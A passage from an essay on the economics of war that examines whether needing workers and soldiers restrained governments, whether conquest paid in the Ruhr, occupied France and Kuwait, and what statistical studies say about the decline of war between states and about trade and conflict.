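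The size of a population was a poor guide to how much it could contribute to a war. Broadberry and Harrison, in *The Economics of World War I* (2005), point out that Britain's colonies, leaving aside dominions such as Canada, had eight times Britain's population but produced only about as much as Britain did. Most of that output fed the people who produced it, and London could not divert it to the war in France. If too many subsistence farmers leave for the army, those who remain cannot feed everyone.

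This reverses part of the consent argument. Peasants were best able to withhold their work from a war because they could live without the state's money. Factory workers were far more valuable to a modern army, but they needed wages to buy bread. Stalin understood the threat from peasants. Collective farming took away their power to withhold food, and millions died in the famine it caused. Harrison credits collective farming with keeping the Soviet war economy from collapsing after 1941.

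Trade may discourage war between trading partners, but it also helped states fight and survive wars by letting them buy from other countries. In both world wars, the alliance with better access to overseas suppliers fed its people better.

### Refusal in 1917 and 1918

Industrial workers and conscripts in Russia eventually rebelled. On 8 March 1917 women in the textile mills of Petrograd went on strike over bread, and within days much of the city had joined them. Troops fired on the crowds on 11 March. The next day regiments of the garrison changed sides, and by 15 March the tsar had abdicated. But the new government kept Russia in the war and launched another offensive that summer. The fighting stopped only after the army had disintegrated and the Bolsheviks had seized power.

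French soldiers refused in a more limited way. After a disastrous offensive in April 1917, men in about half the army's divisions disobeyed orders, mostly orders to attack, but generally kept holding their trenches. Philippe Pétain, the new commander, postponed large offensives and gave the men more leave and better food. Military courts passed about 550 death sentences, but the army carried out fewer than one in ten. The mutineers changed how France fought over the next year, but France stayed in the war.

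In Germany about a million workers struck in January 1918 for food, a peace without annexations and equal voting rights in Prussia. The army took over factories and sent strikers to the front, and in March it began its largest offensive in the west since 1914. By the end of September Germany had lost the war, and the high command told the government to ask for an armistice. A month later sailors prevented a pointless last battle by refusing to put to sea, and their mutiny grew into a revolution that removed the Kaiser and ended the monarchy within two weeks.

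Broadberry and Harrison think morale depended largely on resources, because richer countries could repair it after a setback and poorer ones could not. The events of 1917 fit this quite well. Pétain could offer his troops leave and better rations, whereas the Russian government could not get enough bread to its capital. On this view, the workers' power to stop a war depended on the war going badly, which makes it a weak safeguard against a war that leaders expect to win.

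### Votes, taxes and welfare

Governments also made concessions in return for people's cooperation. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and most women over thirty. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. In 1942, during the Second World War, the British government published the Beveridge Report, which became the plan for its welfare state. Onorato and colleagues cite research linking the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a sharp fall in the share of income going to the richest.

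How much the wars contributed to the growth of welfare and voting rights is debatable. Germany introduced social insurance in peacetime in the 1880s, and Sweden built one of the most generous welfare states after staying out of both wars. Wartime service did not always bring political rights, either. French women worked in munitions factories from 1914 to 1918 but did not get the vote until 1944. At Easter 1917 the Kaiser promised to reform Prussia's unequal voting system, but Prussians got an equal vote only after the 1918 revolution.

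The concessions also made it easier to fight. Onorato and colleagues find that democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population into their armed forces than other states did. Harrison argues that dictators could raise resources through nationalism and a police state instead of the rule of law, and Germany and the Soviet Union took an even larger share of output than the democracies without allowing free elections.

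Hitler's government worried about its own workers because its leaders remembered 1918, and it tried to keep Germans fed by starving the countries it occupied. A government that needs its own people has a reason to look after them, but it may do so at the expense of people it does not need.

### Did needing people prevent wars?

As their armies grew, the great powers fought much less often, going from war in 60 percent of great-power years in the eighteenth century to 25 percent in the nineteenth. But Europe had already had decades of relative peace after 1815 when the continental powers other than Prussia adopted universal conscription, in the 1860s or later. The timing therefore doesn't fit the consent argument's otherwise reasonable explanation that governments became more careful once war required the cooperation of millions. By 1914 every great power on the continent had universal conscription,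 so the sons of influential families were at risk as well as the sons of peasants. This was close to the condition under which Kant expected people to hesitate, except that most of them had little say in the decision, and their leaders still risked war in the July crisis.

The 1930s are better evidence for restraint. British and French leaders gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938 partly because they were militarily weak and partly because they knew how badly their voters wanted to avoid another war. But Germany and Japan also needed millions of workers and soldiers, and they attacked their neighbours anyway. British and French restraint may even have encouraged them.

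The available evidence suggests that needing people to work and fight did little to stop these states from starting wars, though it may have prevented some that, because they never happened, appear in no list of wars. It had far more effect on how long states could fight, how they treated their soldiers and what they owed the survivors. It restrained governments most where citizens could vote and remembered the last war, and much less where a government could silence them.

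### Smaller armies after 1970

Mass armies then declined. Onorato and colleagues attribute this largely to precise long-range weapons, which make a big army less necessary and easier to target. Soviet planners worried about this in the late 1970s because their main war plan relied on a mass army advancing quickly west across Europe. In the data, great powers that acquired cruise missiles mobilised 1.3 percentage points less of their population in wartime, or about 3 points less after allowing for other differences between countries.

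This result is much weaker than the one for railways. The same countries acquired nuclear weapons and other long-range arms at about the same time, and there have been few great-power wars since 1970. France, for example, faced no war after 1970 that required a mass army, so its army might have shrunk even without new weapons. The link between missiles and smaller armies disappears when the researchers leave out both world wars, and they find no statistically significant link between cruise missiles and the end of conscription.

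Popular resistance probably contributed to that. The United States ended its draft in 1973, after years of protest against the Vietnam War. Refusal had worked against conscription, but it did not stop the government from going to war. Thirty years later, American forces invaded Iraq with volunteers.

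## What occupiers gained: the Ruhr, France and Kuwait

A government that wins a war may need work from the people it has conquered as well as from its own. According to the conquest argument, the conquered people will leave, strike or work badly, so the winner will gain little. German workers in the Ruhr did refuse to work for the French in 1923, but most people in occupied France kept working after 1940. In Kuwait in 1990, the main prize was oil, which takes very few workers to produce.

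### The Ruhr, 1923 to 1925

Under the peace treaty of 1919, Germany owed its former enemies reparations, partly in money and partly in goods such as coal and timber. It regularly fell short, and the coal default of January 1923 was the thirty-fourth in thirty-six months, according to Marks's *The Myths of Reparations*. On 11 January, French, Belgian and Italian engineers entered the Ruhr, Germany's main centre of coal, steel and arms production, to get the coal themselves. French and Belgian troops went with them.

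France wanted more than coal. Jeannesson (1996), in *Pourquoi la France a-t-elle occupé la Ruhr ?*, argues that its government also hoped to create a protectorate to keep France safe after its troops' withdrawal from the Rhineland, due in 1935. 1914-1918-online's *Ruhr Occupation* (2016) quotes the premier, Raymond Poincaré, predicting that Germany would "fall to pieces" by March or April. Marks describes a more reluctant Poincaré, who sent troops in only after Britain had rejected milder sanctions and wanted above all to save the peace treaty.

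Germany could not resist militarily, so its government called for passive resistance, which meant refusing to work for or obey the occupiers. Coal companies moved to Hamburg with their files. After French soldiers arrested five coal owners for refusing to deliver, 75,000 workers went on strike, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Railwaymen removed rails and blocked the lines with idle wagons. But not every miner stopped digging. *A History of the German Republic* (Rosenberg, 1936) recounts that miners worked until French troops arrived, then left, and later went back to work.

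The refusal cut coal deliveries sharply. The monthly averages below come from Hansard (1924), the record of British parliamentary debates, and include coke, converted to its coal equivalent.

| Period | Tons a month | % of 1922 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1922 | 1,505,000 | 100 |
| January to September 1923 (passive resistance) | 547,700 | 36 |
| October 1923 to January 1924 | 996,400 | 66 |

During passive resistance, about 130,000 tons of the monthly total was coal that Germany still sent to Italy. Without it, the average falls to 418,000 tons, or 28 percent of the 1922 level.

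The strikers held out for more than eight months because the German government was paying them. It subsidised workers, owners and firms with newly printed money, as German History in Documents and Images' *Wallpapering with Worthless Banknotes* explains. The mark, which had been losing value since the war, now collapsed, and by the end of November 1923 a dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks. Some industrialists profited from this. Price (1923), in *Morgan Philips Price on the End of Passive Resistance in the Ruhr*, reported that the central bank had given industrial trusts foreign currency to rebuild their coking ovens when a pound cost 20,000 marks, and that some trusts repaid it in marks when a pound cost a million, returning about a fiftieth of its value.

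The occupiers responded by sealing the Ruhr's border with the rest of Germany, running the railways themselves and expelling German officials with their families. Their blockade disrupted food supplies so badly that 300,000 starving children had to leave for farms elsewhere in Germany. Workers in Duisburg still demonstrated to continue the resistance, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Workers in Duisburg Demonstrate in Favor of Maintaining Passive Resistance*. But food riots broke out across the Ruhr, and the government could no longer pay for the campaign because nobody wanted its currency. Gustav Stresemann, who had become chancellor in August, ended the campaign on 26 September.

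At first the occupation barely paid for itself. Poincaré's accounts up to 1 May, published in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Ruhr Occupation* (1923), listed costs of 63.65 million francs and receipts of 72.68 million. About half the receipts were seized coal and coke, and the rest came from customs, export licences, forests and fines. Poincaré reported a profit of only about 9 million francs, even though he had an interest in showing a larger one.

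Receipts rose after resistance ended. Marks puts the occupying powers' final gain at nearly 900 million gold marks after all expenses, including the cost of occupying the Rhineland. According to 1914-1918-online, France got little material benefit. The disagreement is partly about what to compare the gain with. The Allies seriously expected about 50 billion gold marks from Germany, and the Ruhr brought in less than 2 percent of that. Marks argues that France would otherwise have got nothing, since Britain was proposing to let Germany off all payments for four years.

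France made a modest profit from occupying the Ruhr but lost the means of doing so again, a loss that does not appear in these accounts. The franc was falling and France needed American loans, so it had to accept the Dawes Plan of 1924, a new schedule of reparations backed by a large international loan to Germany. The American bankers insisted on terms that made it almost impossible to punish a future default. Germany then paid nearly everything the plan required, largely with borrowed foreign money, and the last occupying troops left in August 1925.

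While it lasted, passive resistance had the effect that the conquest argument predicts. But it damaged Germany's economy far more than France's, and it ended nearly two years before the troops left.

### France, 1940 to 1944

Germany defeated France in six weeks and left a French government in office at Vichy under Marshal Philippe Pétain. Hitler at first had little use for French industry, but after his invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in the winter of 1941–42, he wanted as much as France could produce.

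Germany charged France for its own occupation, at 400 million francs a day at first, 300 million from May 1941 and 500 million from December 1942. This was far more than the occupation cost. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) explains how Germany used the payments to buy French goods. Suppose a French factory sold lorries to the German army for a million francs. The army paid from an account at the Banque de France, which the bank had filled on the French government's behalf. The factory was paid, but France had lost the lorries. To stop the new money from driving up prices, the French government froze wages, rationed goods and pushed banks and savers into buying its bonds, so that it could repay the Banque de France. French savers ended up holding their own government's debt in place of the goods that had gone to Germany.

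Germany made French goods even cheaper for its soldiers by fixing the mark at 20 francs, about 50 percent too high. A soldier with ten marks could spend 200 francs in Paris instead of about 133. The occupiers also used their francs to buy on the black market (Oosterlinck, 2023).

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | % of French GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 (part of the year) | 81.6 | 19.5 |
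| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8 |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9 |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5 |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 206.3 | 27.9 |

These percentages are somewhat too high, because official GDP left out much of the black market. But the payments exclude the goods that Germany seized, mostly in 1940. After adjusting for inflation, Occhino and colleagues estimate that the payments came to 111 percent of France's 1939 output. The reparations bill that Germany had defaulted on between the wars was 83 percent of a year's output. Occhino and colleagues also cite an estimate that Germany raised 40 percent as much revenue from all the occupied countries as from its own taxes, and that 42 percent of this revenue came from France. France alone therefore provided revenue equal to about a sixth of Germany's domestic taxes.

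Germany got all this without having to run France. A few thousand German police relied on roughly 100,000 French police and gendarmes, while most of the German soldiers in France were there to fight off an Allied landing or to rest between campaigns. Vichy's ministers believed cooperation was a lesser evil than direct German rule, and some hoped for a good place in a German-run Europe. They were also determined to protect the franc and holders of government bonds. White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* attributes the steady flow of resources to collaboration by the elite and acquiescence by most of the population.

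Most French people had little choice but to work. By 1944 wages had risen by about 60 percent while official prices had risen by 150 percent, so an average wage bought about a third less than before, even for someone who never used the black market. Anyone who stayed at home in protest would have had no income, because no government was printing money to pay strikers as Berlin had during the Ruhr occupation.

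Germany could not have continued at this rate for long. The French economy shrank quickly under the burden, and the model Occhino and colleagues used implies that the payments required the French to consume 16 percent less for twenty years. The published version, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008), describes its estimates of the burden as lower bounds.

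### Taking the workers too

According to the conquest argument, seizing a country is like seizing a hairdressing salon whose staff can leave. Germany dealt with this problem by seizing workers as well.

Germany had kept about a million French prisoners of war and put them to work. In 1942 Fritz Sauckel, the official in charge of finding labour for Germany, also demanded 150,000 skilled French workers. Pierre Laval, the head of the Vichy government, proposed that Germany release one prisoner for every three workers who went. Too few volunteered, and in February 1943 Vichy introduced compulsory labour service for young men. By that autumn 649,000 French civilians and 739,000 prisoners were working in Germany, about a tenth of the French labour force. Germany took workers from other occupied countries too. The historian Ulrich Herbert counted about 7.6 million foreign workers and prisoners in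 Germany in August 1944, roughly a quarter of the workforce.

According to German surveys, French workers in Germany were 80 to 100 percent as productive as Germans. Occhino and colleagues warn that racist ideas influenced such surveys, but the results don't support the hope that forced workers will produce almost nothing. Guards could see whether a man was making shells, and he needed his rations, so he had reason to work.

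Taking workers to Germany had drawbacks. Many young Frenchmen joined the Resistance to avoid being sent there. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wanted workers left in France, because French factories could not produce more for Germany while Sauckel was removing their staff. He eventually exempted workers in selected French plants from the draft. Skilled workers were worth most to Germany alongside the machines and colleagues they knew. The conquest argument is therefore right that a conqueror loses something by moving them, but wrong that the conqueror cannot benefit from their skills.

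### Liberman's case for ruthless conquest

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) uses historical cases to argue that ruthless invaders can profit from occupying industrial societies. Besides the Ruhr and Nazi-occupied Europe, the book covers Belgium in the First World War, the Japanese empire and Soviet rule in eastern Europe.

Hardly anyone disputes that rich societies have more to take. Liberman adds that they are also easier to coerce, because townspeople, unlike peasants, depend on shops and wages that an occupier can control. Railways and telephones help police reach trouble quickly. If the punishment is severe enough, people find it safer to cooperate, and strikes and sabotage stay small. On this account, the French failed in the early months in the Ruhr, as the Germans had in Belgium, because they were not ruthless enough. Liberman blames the decline of the French economy after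 1940 on shortages of raw materials rather than resistance. He treats a conquered industrial country as adding at least half as much to the conqueror's economic strength as a committed ally of the same size.

The fullest reply is *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999). One objection is that Liberman can only study countries that someone conquered and then tried to exploit, and a country that falls easily may also be easy to hold. France collapsed in six weeks and then mostly cooperated. Britain might have been much harder to control after a defeat in 1940, but it is not among the cases because Germany never conquered it.

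Brooks also doubts that the Soviet empire made money. Moscow took a great deal out of East Germany just after the war, but later it subsidised its allies. A 1988 report put the subsidy at $17 billion a year, which shocked the Soviet premier. Liberman counts the eastern European allies' military spending, which was larger than the subsidies, as a gain to Moscow. Brooks replies that nobody knew whether those armies would have fought for the Soviet Union. His doubt is fair, because Soviet troops had already put down reforms or revolts in two of the countries.

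Liberman's accounts also leave out the cost of winning the war and any retaliation from other countries. The omission is reasonable because the question was whether an occupied economy yields a surplus, but a ruler deciding whether to invade has to count both. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* makes the related criticism that Japan and the Soviet Union provoked stronger rivals through their conquests. Germany did too. It extracted more than a year's output from France, but by 1945 it had lost the war and much of its territory.

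Brooks's more original argument is that advanced economies have changed since 1945 in ways that reduce what a conqueror can gain, even if nobody resists. The most skilled people are often the ones best able to leave, and investors won't put money into risky new products that a conqueror might confiscate. A captured factory may make only the gearbox of a car whose other parts come from five countries. Supervision is also harder, because a guard can count the coal a miner digs but cannot tell whether an engineer is thinking or pretending to. Close surveillance also discourages the new ideas that made the economy valuable. Liberman answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that computers and cameras help the police as much as they help dissidents. They may help an occupier prevent revolt, but they do little about an engineer who has stopped having ideas. However, Brooks reasons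 from economic theory and has no case of a conquered modern high-technology economy to show that the losses would be large.

### Where brutality did not pay

Germany did not gain the most from the occupied Soviet lands, although its rule there was far more murderous than in France. This suggests that ruthlessness was not the main thing that made occupation profitable. Around three million Soviet prisoners of war died in German hands, most of them from hunger, cold, disease or shooting. German planners expected tens of millions of civilians to starve so that Ukraine's grain could feed the German army and German cities.

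The historian Alexander Dallin, in *German Rule in Russia* (1957), estimated that Germany got about a seventh as much from the occupied Soviet territories as it did from France. The estimate leaves out most of the food the German army ate there and the labour of more than two million Soviet civilians put to work in Germany, so the true gap was smaller. Even so, Germany got remarkably little from a region that included the richest farmland in Europe and one of its largest coalfields.

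The region differed from France in more than the level of violence. It was poorer, and the front ran through it. Soviet officials had also moved more than 1,500 factories east and wrecked mines and power stations before they retreated. But the occupiers were partly to blame, because they too destroyed much of what would have made the region useful. They killed or drove away many of the people who could have run it, kept the hated collective farms, gave villagers good reasons to join the partisans, and left workers who expected to starve either way with little reason to cooperate.

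The Wilson Quarterly (2008) quotes Occhino and colleagues' conclusion that France probably represents the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact." Leaving the state intact was an important part of how the Germans exploited France. They threatened terrible punishment and carried it out against Jews, resisters and hostages, but most people who went to work could expect to be paid and left alone. Liberman's argument is more convincing as a claim about threats combined with some reward for obedience than as a claim about brutality.

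### Kuwait, 1990 to 1991

When its eight-year war with Iran ended in 1988, Iraq owed roughly $80 billion, perhaps half of it to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. It depended on oil sales to repay this, but the price of oil fell from about $20 a barrel in January 1990 to about $14 in June. Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, blamed Kuwait for pumping more than it had agreed to, accused it of taking oil from a field on the border, and wanted it to write off its loans to Iraq. His army invaded Kuwait on 2 August and controlled the country within two days.

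Iraq and Kuwait each had around a tenth of the world's known oil reserves. At 1.5 million barrels a day and $18 a barrel, Kuwait's oil would have brought in about $10 billion a year before costs. Even if Iraq had kept all of that, it would have needed eight years to raise $80 billion. But the invasion also got rid of one large creditor and gave Saddam more influence over the price of oil.

Kuwaitis could not have protected this wealth by refusing to work. Foreigners made up more than four-fifths of the labour force, and the oil industry employed only one or two percent of all workers. Iraq had experienced oil engineers who could have replaced those who left. More than half the population left, and many of the Kuwaitis who remained stayed away from their jobs. A small armed resistance attacked Iraqi soldiers, who tortured and killed people in return.

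The occupiers took gold and banknotes from the central bank, along with airliners, museum collections and many cars. They could not reach Kuwait's foreign investments, worth around $100 billion, which the government in exile still controlled. Brooks cites a report that when the Iraqis searched the computers of banks in Kuwait City, the cash in the accounts had already been transferred abroad electronically.

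Other countries stopped Iraq from profiting from Kuwait's oil almost at once. On 6 August the United Nations Security Council banned trade with Iraq and occupied Kuwait. Turkey and Saudi Arabia then closed the pipelines that carried most of Iraq's exports. Iraq had earned around $15 billion from its own oil in 1989, so it was losing more in sales each year than Kuwait's oil could have added. It also had to keep several hundred thousand soldiers in and around Kuwait.

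An American-led coalition began bombing in January 1991 and drove the Iraqi army out at the end of February. The retreating Iraqis set fire to more than 600 oil wells, which took until November to put out. Iraq later paid $52.4 billion in compensation from its oil revenue, finishing only in 2022. Kuwait's oil needed few workers, but it was easy to embargo and burn.

### Do states fight to take oil?

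One invasion is not enough to show whether countries with this kind of wealth attract conquerors. In *Petro-Aggression* (2013), the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that oil exporters are more often dangerous to their neighbours. He defines a petrostate as a country whose net oil exports are worth at least 10 percent of its GDP. Since the early 1970s, petrostates have been involved in military disputes with other states, from threats of force to full wars, about 50 percent more often than other countries. For petrostates with revolutionary governments, such as Iraq under Saddam and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi, the rate was more than three times that of a typical state.

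Colgan's explanation is closer to the consent argument than to the conquest argument. Revolutionary leaders tend to take risks, and oil money makes them less answerable at home for the results. Under cautious leaders, oil can instead give a government good reasons to avoid conflict. There have been only a handful of revolutionary petrostates, so his finding depends heavily on the personalities of Saddam and Gaddafi.

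In *Fueling the Fire*, an article from the same year, Colgan links oil to between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973. He identifies eight ways oil can contribute to war, including by funding rebels and provoking disputes over shipping routes. He thinks the danger of wars to seize oilfields is exaggerated.

Emily Meierding goes further in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), finding no case in a century of conflicts between states in which a country started a major war mainly to take another's oil. Four obstacles discourage such wars. An invasion may wreck the oilfields, the occupier has to guard long pipelines against sabotage, other countries may retaliate, and foreign oil companies may refuse to invest in stolen fields. States have fought for oil during wars already under way, as Germany did in the Caucasus in 1942, but otherwise they have had at most minor clashes over it.

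Kuwait is the hardest case for this view. Meierding argues that Saddam invaded because he believed the United States was trying to bring him down and that Kuwait's overproduction was part of the plan, so oil was a means of survival rather than his goal. There is evidence that he believed this, but whether oil was the means or the goal matters less to the argument about conquest than to the history of his motives. Either way, he was desperate for money and chose a neighbour whose wealth he expected to be able to use. Seizing Kuwait would have done much less to relieve his debts if its economy had depended on banking and software.

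Meierding's evidence still bears on what would happen if more of the world's sources of wealth could run without their owners' cooperation. Oil has been such a source for a century, and wars to conquer it have been very rare. Three of the four obstacles have little to do with workers. The fourth, companies' reluctance to invest, comes mainly from concerns about money and legal risk, although the companies also bring skills that an occupier may lack.

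### What decided whether conquest paid

Germany took more than a year's worth of output from France, even though millions of French workers might have refused to work. The Ruhr yielded its occupiers a modest profit, most of it after the strikes had ended. Iraq got some loot from Kuwait and a ruinous defeat. If the need for workers were decisive, the order should have been almost the reverse, with Kuwait the best of the three conquests and France the worst.

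Brutality does not explain this order either. Iraq was much harsher in Kuwait than France was in the Ruhr, but it gained less. Brutality mattered when people also depended on wages and food, and a local government would pass on the occupier's orders. Germany had all three in France. In the Ruhr, the German government paid people to disobey, and deliveries recovered only when it stopped.

The response of other countries explains more. After June 1940 nobody could force Germany out of France for four years, so Germany had time to collect. France had to leave the Ruhr because it needed loans from countries that wanted it out. Iraq faced an embargo within four days of invading Kuwait and an overwhelming attack within six months. Outside pressure or force, rather than workers' refusal, ended each occupation.

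The response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait depended partly on what Iraq had seized. Iraq now controlled a fifth of the world's known oil and had an army next to Saudi Arabia's fields. This threatened every country that imported oil, and most of them joined the embargo. A conqueror who takes something valuable that needs few workers may therefore face fewer strikes but more enemies. This protection is not fully dependable, because other countries have to be both willing and able to act. They were in 1990, shortly after the Cold War had stopped dividing the Security Council, but not in 1940, when Germany conquered France.

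Because occupiers needed workers, deliveries from the Ruhr stayed at about a quarter of their old level for most of a year, and Germany had to choose between running French factories and emptying them of workers. An occupier with machines that could do the work would have avoided both problems. That could occasionally persuade a ruler who is unsure whether an invasion would be worthwhile, but a ruler who expects an embargo or a counterattack would still face those larger losses.

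## The decline of war between states since 1945

The Korean War, which ended in 1953, was the last full-scale war between great powers. Wars between smaller states also became rarer over the following decades, while industry spread to most of the world and trade grew faster than output. Industry and trade may have caused the decline, but so may nuclear weapons, American alliances and a legal ban on conquest, which also date from the 1940s, and it is hard to tell which of these factors mattered. Conflicts between states have since become more common again.

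### The record up to 2025

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden records an armed conflict when fighting that involves at least one state kills at least 25 people in a year, and a war when it kills at least 1,000. In some years of the 2000s it found no conflicts between states. It counted two in 2023 and eight in 2025, the most in any year since its records began in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). The Peace Research Institute Oslo lists fighting between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia, along with several confrontations involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States.

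Most conflicts still take place inside states. These made up 57 of the record 65 conflicts that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted in 2025, but deaths did not follow the same pattern.

| Organised violence in 2025 | Deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Conflicts involving at least one state | about 153,000 |
| of these, Russia and Ukraine | at least 94,700 |
| Deliberate attacks on civilians | about 76,500 |
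| Conflicts between non-state groups, such as drug cartels | about 14,500 |

The first figure comes from Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, and the others from Uppsala. One war between states killed more people than the other 64 conflicts combined. Worldwide, 153,000 deaths is about 1.9 per 100,000 people. The rate was roughly ten times higher at the worst point of the Korean War and well below one in the mid-2000s. Rustad adds that the rise in conflicts between states continued in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran.

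### A real decline or a lucky run?

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a real decline in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which treats the rarity of war since 1945 as part of a much longer fall in violence. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether chance could explain that rarity. He used the wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to build models in which the risk of war stays constant. These models often produced quiet periods like the one since 1945 and violent ones like the thirty years before it. He estimated that the quiet would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could statistically rule out chance.

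A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose gigantic wars break out at random, on average once every 40 years. The chance of going 80 years without one is e⁻², or about 14 percent. If the risk had halved in 1945, the chance would be about 37 percent. We can't tell from a single quiet period of 80 years which risk is the true one, so Clauset's result is consistent with a large fall in risk that nobody can yet detect.

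The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he measured how often states with a realistic chance of fighting each other used force, and found no steady decline over two centuries. The rate fell only after the Cold War. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow into enormous ones.

Harrison and Wolf (2009), in *The Frequency of Wars*, counted the pairs of states in a militarised dispute each year from 1870 to 2001. A dispute could be a war or a display of force, such as sending warships. The number of pairs in dispute grew by about 2¼ percent a year, or about 18-fold over the 131 years. Meanwhile, the number of independent states rose from fewer than 50 to more than 180, mostly because empires broke up, and the number of possible pairs grew about 17-fold, from around 1,000 to over 17,000. The risk for an average pair therefore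 ended up roughly where it had started, after rising for the first eighty years and then falling for forty.

Nils Petter Gleditsch, a peace researcher, objected to an earlier count of this kind because one war against a large coalition adds many pairs of opponents, including distant allies who send a few soldiers and never fight. Harrison and Wolf reply that if such allies were inflating the count, the average distance between opponents should have grown, but it fell by half between the 1950s and the 1990s. They suspect that trade and democracy gave states more capacity to fight as well as more reasons not to, which is a version of the capacity objection.

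The number of conflicts per pair of states suits the trade argument better than the raw count, because the argument is about the risk between two partners. But it also makes the modern world look too peaceful, because newly independent states added thousands of pairs that were never likely to fight, such as Latvia and Botswana. The safest conclusion is that wars between great powers became much rarer after 1945, while smaller confrontations did not clearly become rarer until late in the century.

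### Schumpeter and the investment-war trade-off

In Schumpeter's theory, industry itself makes states more peaceful. Chatagnier and Castelli (2016) put the theory in testable form in *A Modern Peace?*. They argue that farming states grow by acquiring land, while industrial states grow by investing in better ways of making things. Money an industrial state spends on fighting therefore cannot go into innovation and growth. They call this the investment-war trade-off.

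A government with $10 billion could invest it at home or spend it on seizing a province that would bring in $400 million a year. In a poor farming country, investment at home might return 2 percent, or $200 million a year, so conquest looks like the better use of the money. If industry raises the return to 8 percent, the same money earns $800 million a year at home, twice what the province would bring in. The income given up by choosing conquest is separate from any lost trade, so even a country that traded with nobody would lose it.

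Schumpeter also proposed a political mechanism, similar to the consent argument. Industry creates a business class that wants profits rather than glory, and industry's demand for labour raises "the economic level and social power of the workers" until governments have to take notice of them.

He expected attitudes to change more slowly than the economy, so wars could still happen as leftovers from an older society. Chatagnier and Castelli suspect that the nationalist ideologies behind both world wars were such leftovers. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory difficult to refute, because a defender can blame any war by an industrial country on old habits. Germany, for example, was one of the world's most industrial countries in both 1914 and 1939.

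Their statistics start in 1960, so this problem doesn't affect them. They used 3,853 observations up to 2007, each covering one country in one year. For each, they recorded whether the country entered a new dispute that killed at least one person, and how much of its GDP came from industry. They allowed for income, military power, total trade and democracy, and ran further versions with three different measures of capitalism.

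In three of the four versions, a country with no industry had a roughly 10 to 15 percent chance of entering a deadly dispute in a given year, compared with about 0.5 to 1.5 percent for a country at the highest levels of industry. Few countries are near either extreme. For a smaller difference, the estimates imply that the odds of a deadly dispute are about a quarter to a third lower when industry's share of GDP is 10 percentage points higher. The version that allows for openness to foreign capital covers fewer years, and its estimate is similar but not statistically significant. A separate analysis of pairs of countries up to 2002 found that disputes were less likely when the more industrial country in the pair had a higher level of industry.

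These estimates measure the effects of industry and services relative to farming. In the basic country-level version, a larger service sector reduced disputes at least as much as a larger industrial sector, which might mean only that countries fight less when they farm less. But services made no significant difference in the analysis of pairs of countries, which fits Schumpeter's argument better.

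The measure of industry is also a problem. Chatagnier and Castelli wanted to separate manufacturing countries from rich exporters of raw materials. But the World Bank figure they used covers mining, construction, electricity, water and gas as well as manufacturing, according to QoG's *Industry (including construction), value added (% of GDP)*. World Bank wording for a related figure, reproduced in IndexMundi's *IBRD only*, includes oil production in mining. By this measure, industry made up well over half of Saudi Arabia's GDP in 2008 but less than a third of Germany's.

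So the study counts oil states among the most industrial countries. If such states get into more disputes than others, as Colgan found, this mistake makes industrial countries look less peaceful than they are. It could have the opposite effect if the sample contains many small oil exporters that rarely get into disputes. The World Bank reports manufacturing separately, so repeating the analysis with that figure would be a useful check.

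### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Research on trade and war since 1945 has produced contradictory results, partly because scholars measure dependence differently. In work published in 1997 and 1999, John Oneal and Bruce Russett measured trade between two countries as a share of each economy, and used the figure for the less dependent country. They found that pairs with more trade by this measure had fewer militarised disputes, even after allowing for democracy, alliances and distance.

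Katherine Barbieri found the reverse, first for 1870 to 1938 and then for a longer period in *The Liberal Illusion* (2002). She measured a partner's share of a country's total trade instead. The two measures can differ a lot, as they did for Germany in 1913. If a country trades very little, one neighbour can account for most of its foreign trade and still hardly matter to its economy.

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) point out in *Make Trade Not War?* that Barbieri's work also fails to account for distance. Neighbours trade more and have more to fight about, so a study that ignores distance can make trade seem to raise the risk of war.

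Their explanation for the mixed record is that trade with a rival makes war with it less likely, while trade with other countries makes that war more likely. A country that buys most of its machinery from a neighbour has a strong reason to avoid fighting it. If the country could buy the same machinery from ten other places, war with the neighbour would do it less harm, and it would have less reason to make concessions. In the bargaining model, trade between two countries widens the range of settlements both would accept, and their trade with others narrows it.

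To test this, they examined 223,788 observations from between 1950 and 2000, each covering one pair of countries in one year. Militarised disputes occurred in 1,223 of them, or 0.55 percent. The researchers used trade figures from four years earlier, so that a dispute could not immediately affect the figures. They also checked that fighting mainly cuts trade between the opponents. During a conflict, that trade fell by more than 35 percent and took about 17 years to recover fully, while the opponents' imports from other countries fell by around 5 percent at most.

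They then estimated the risk of a dispute in 2000 between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, and recalculated it as if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

| Trade with each other | Trade with other countries | Yearly risk of a dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 level | 2000 level | 4.46% |
| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.81% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 3.41% |
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 3.67% |

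Thirty years of growing trade therefore raised the risk of conflict between nearby countries by about a fifth, from 3.67 to 4.46 percent. The effect was tiny for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart. Martin and colleagues add that global trade should make a world war between two large blocs less likely, because neither bloc would have many outsiders left to trade with.

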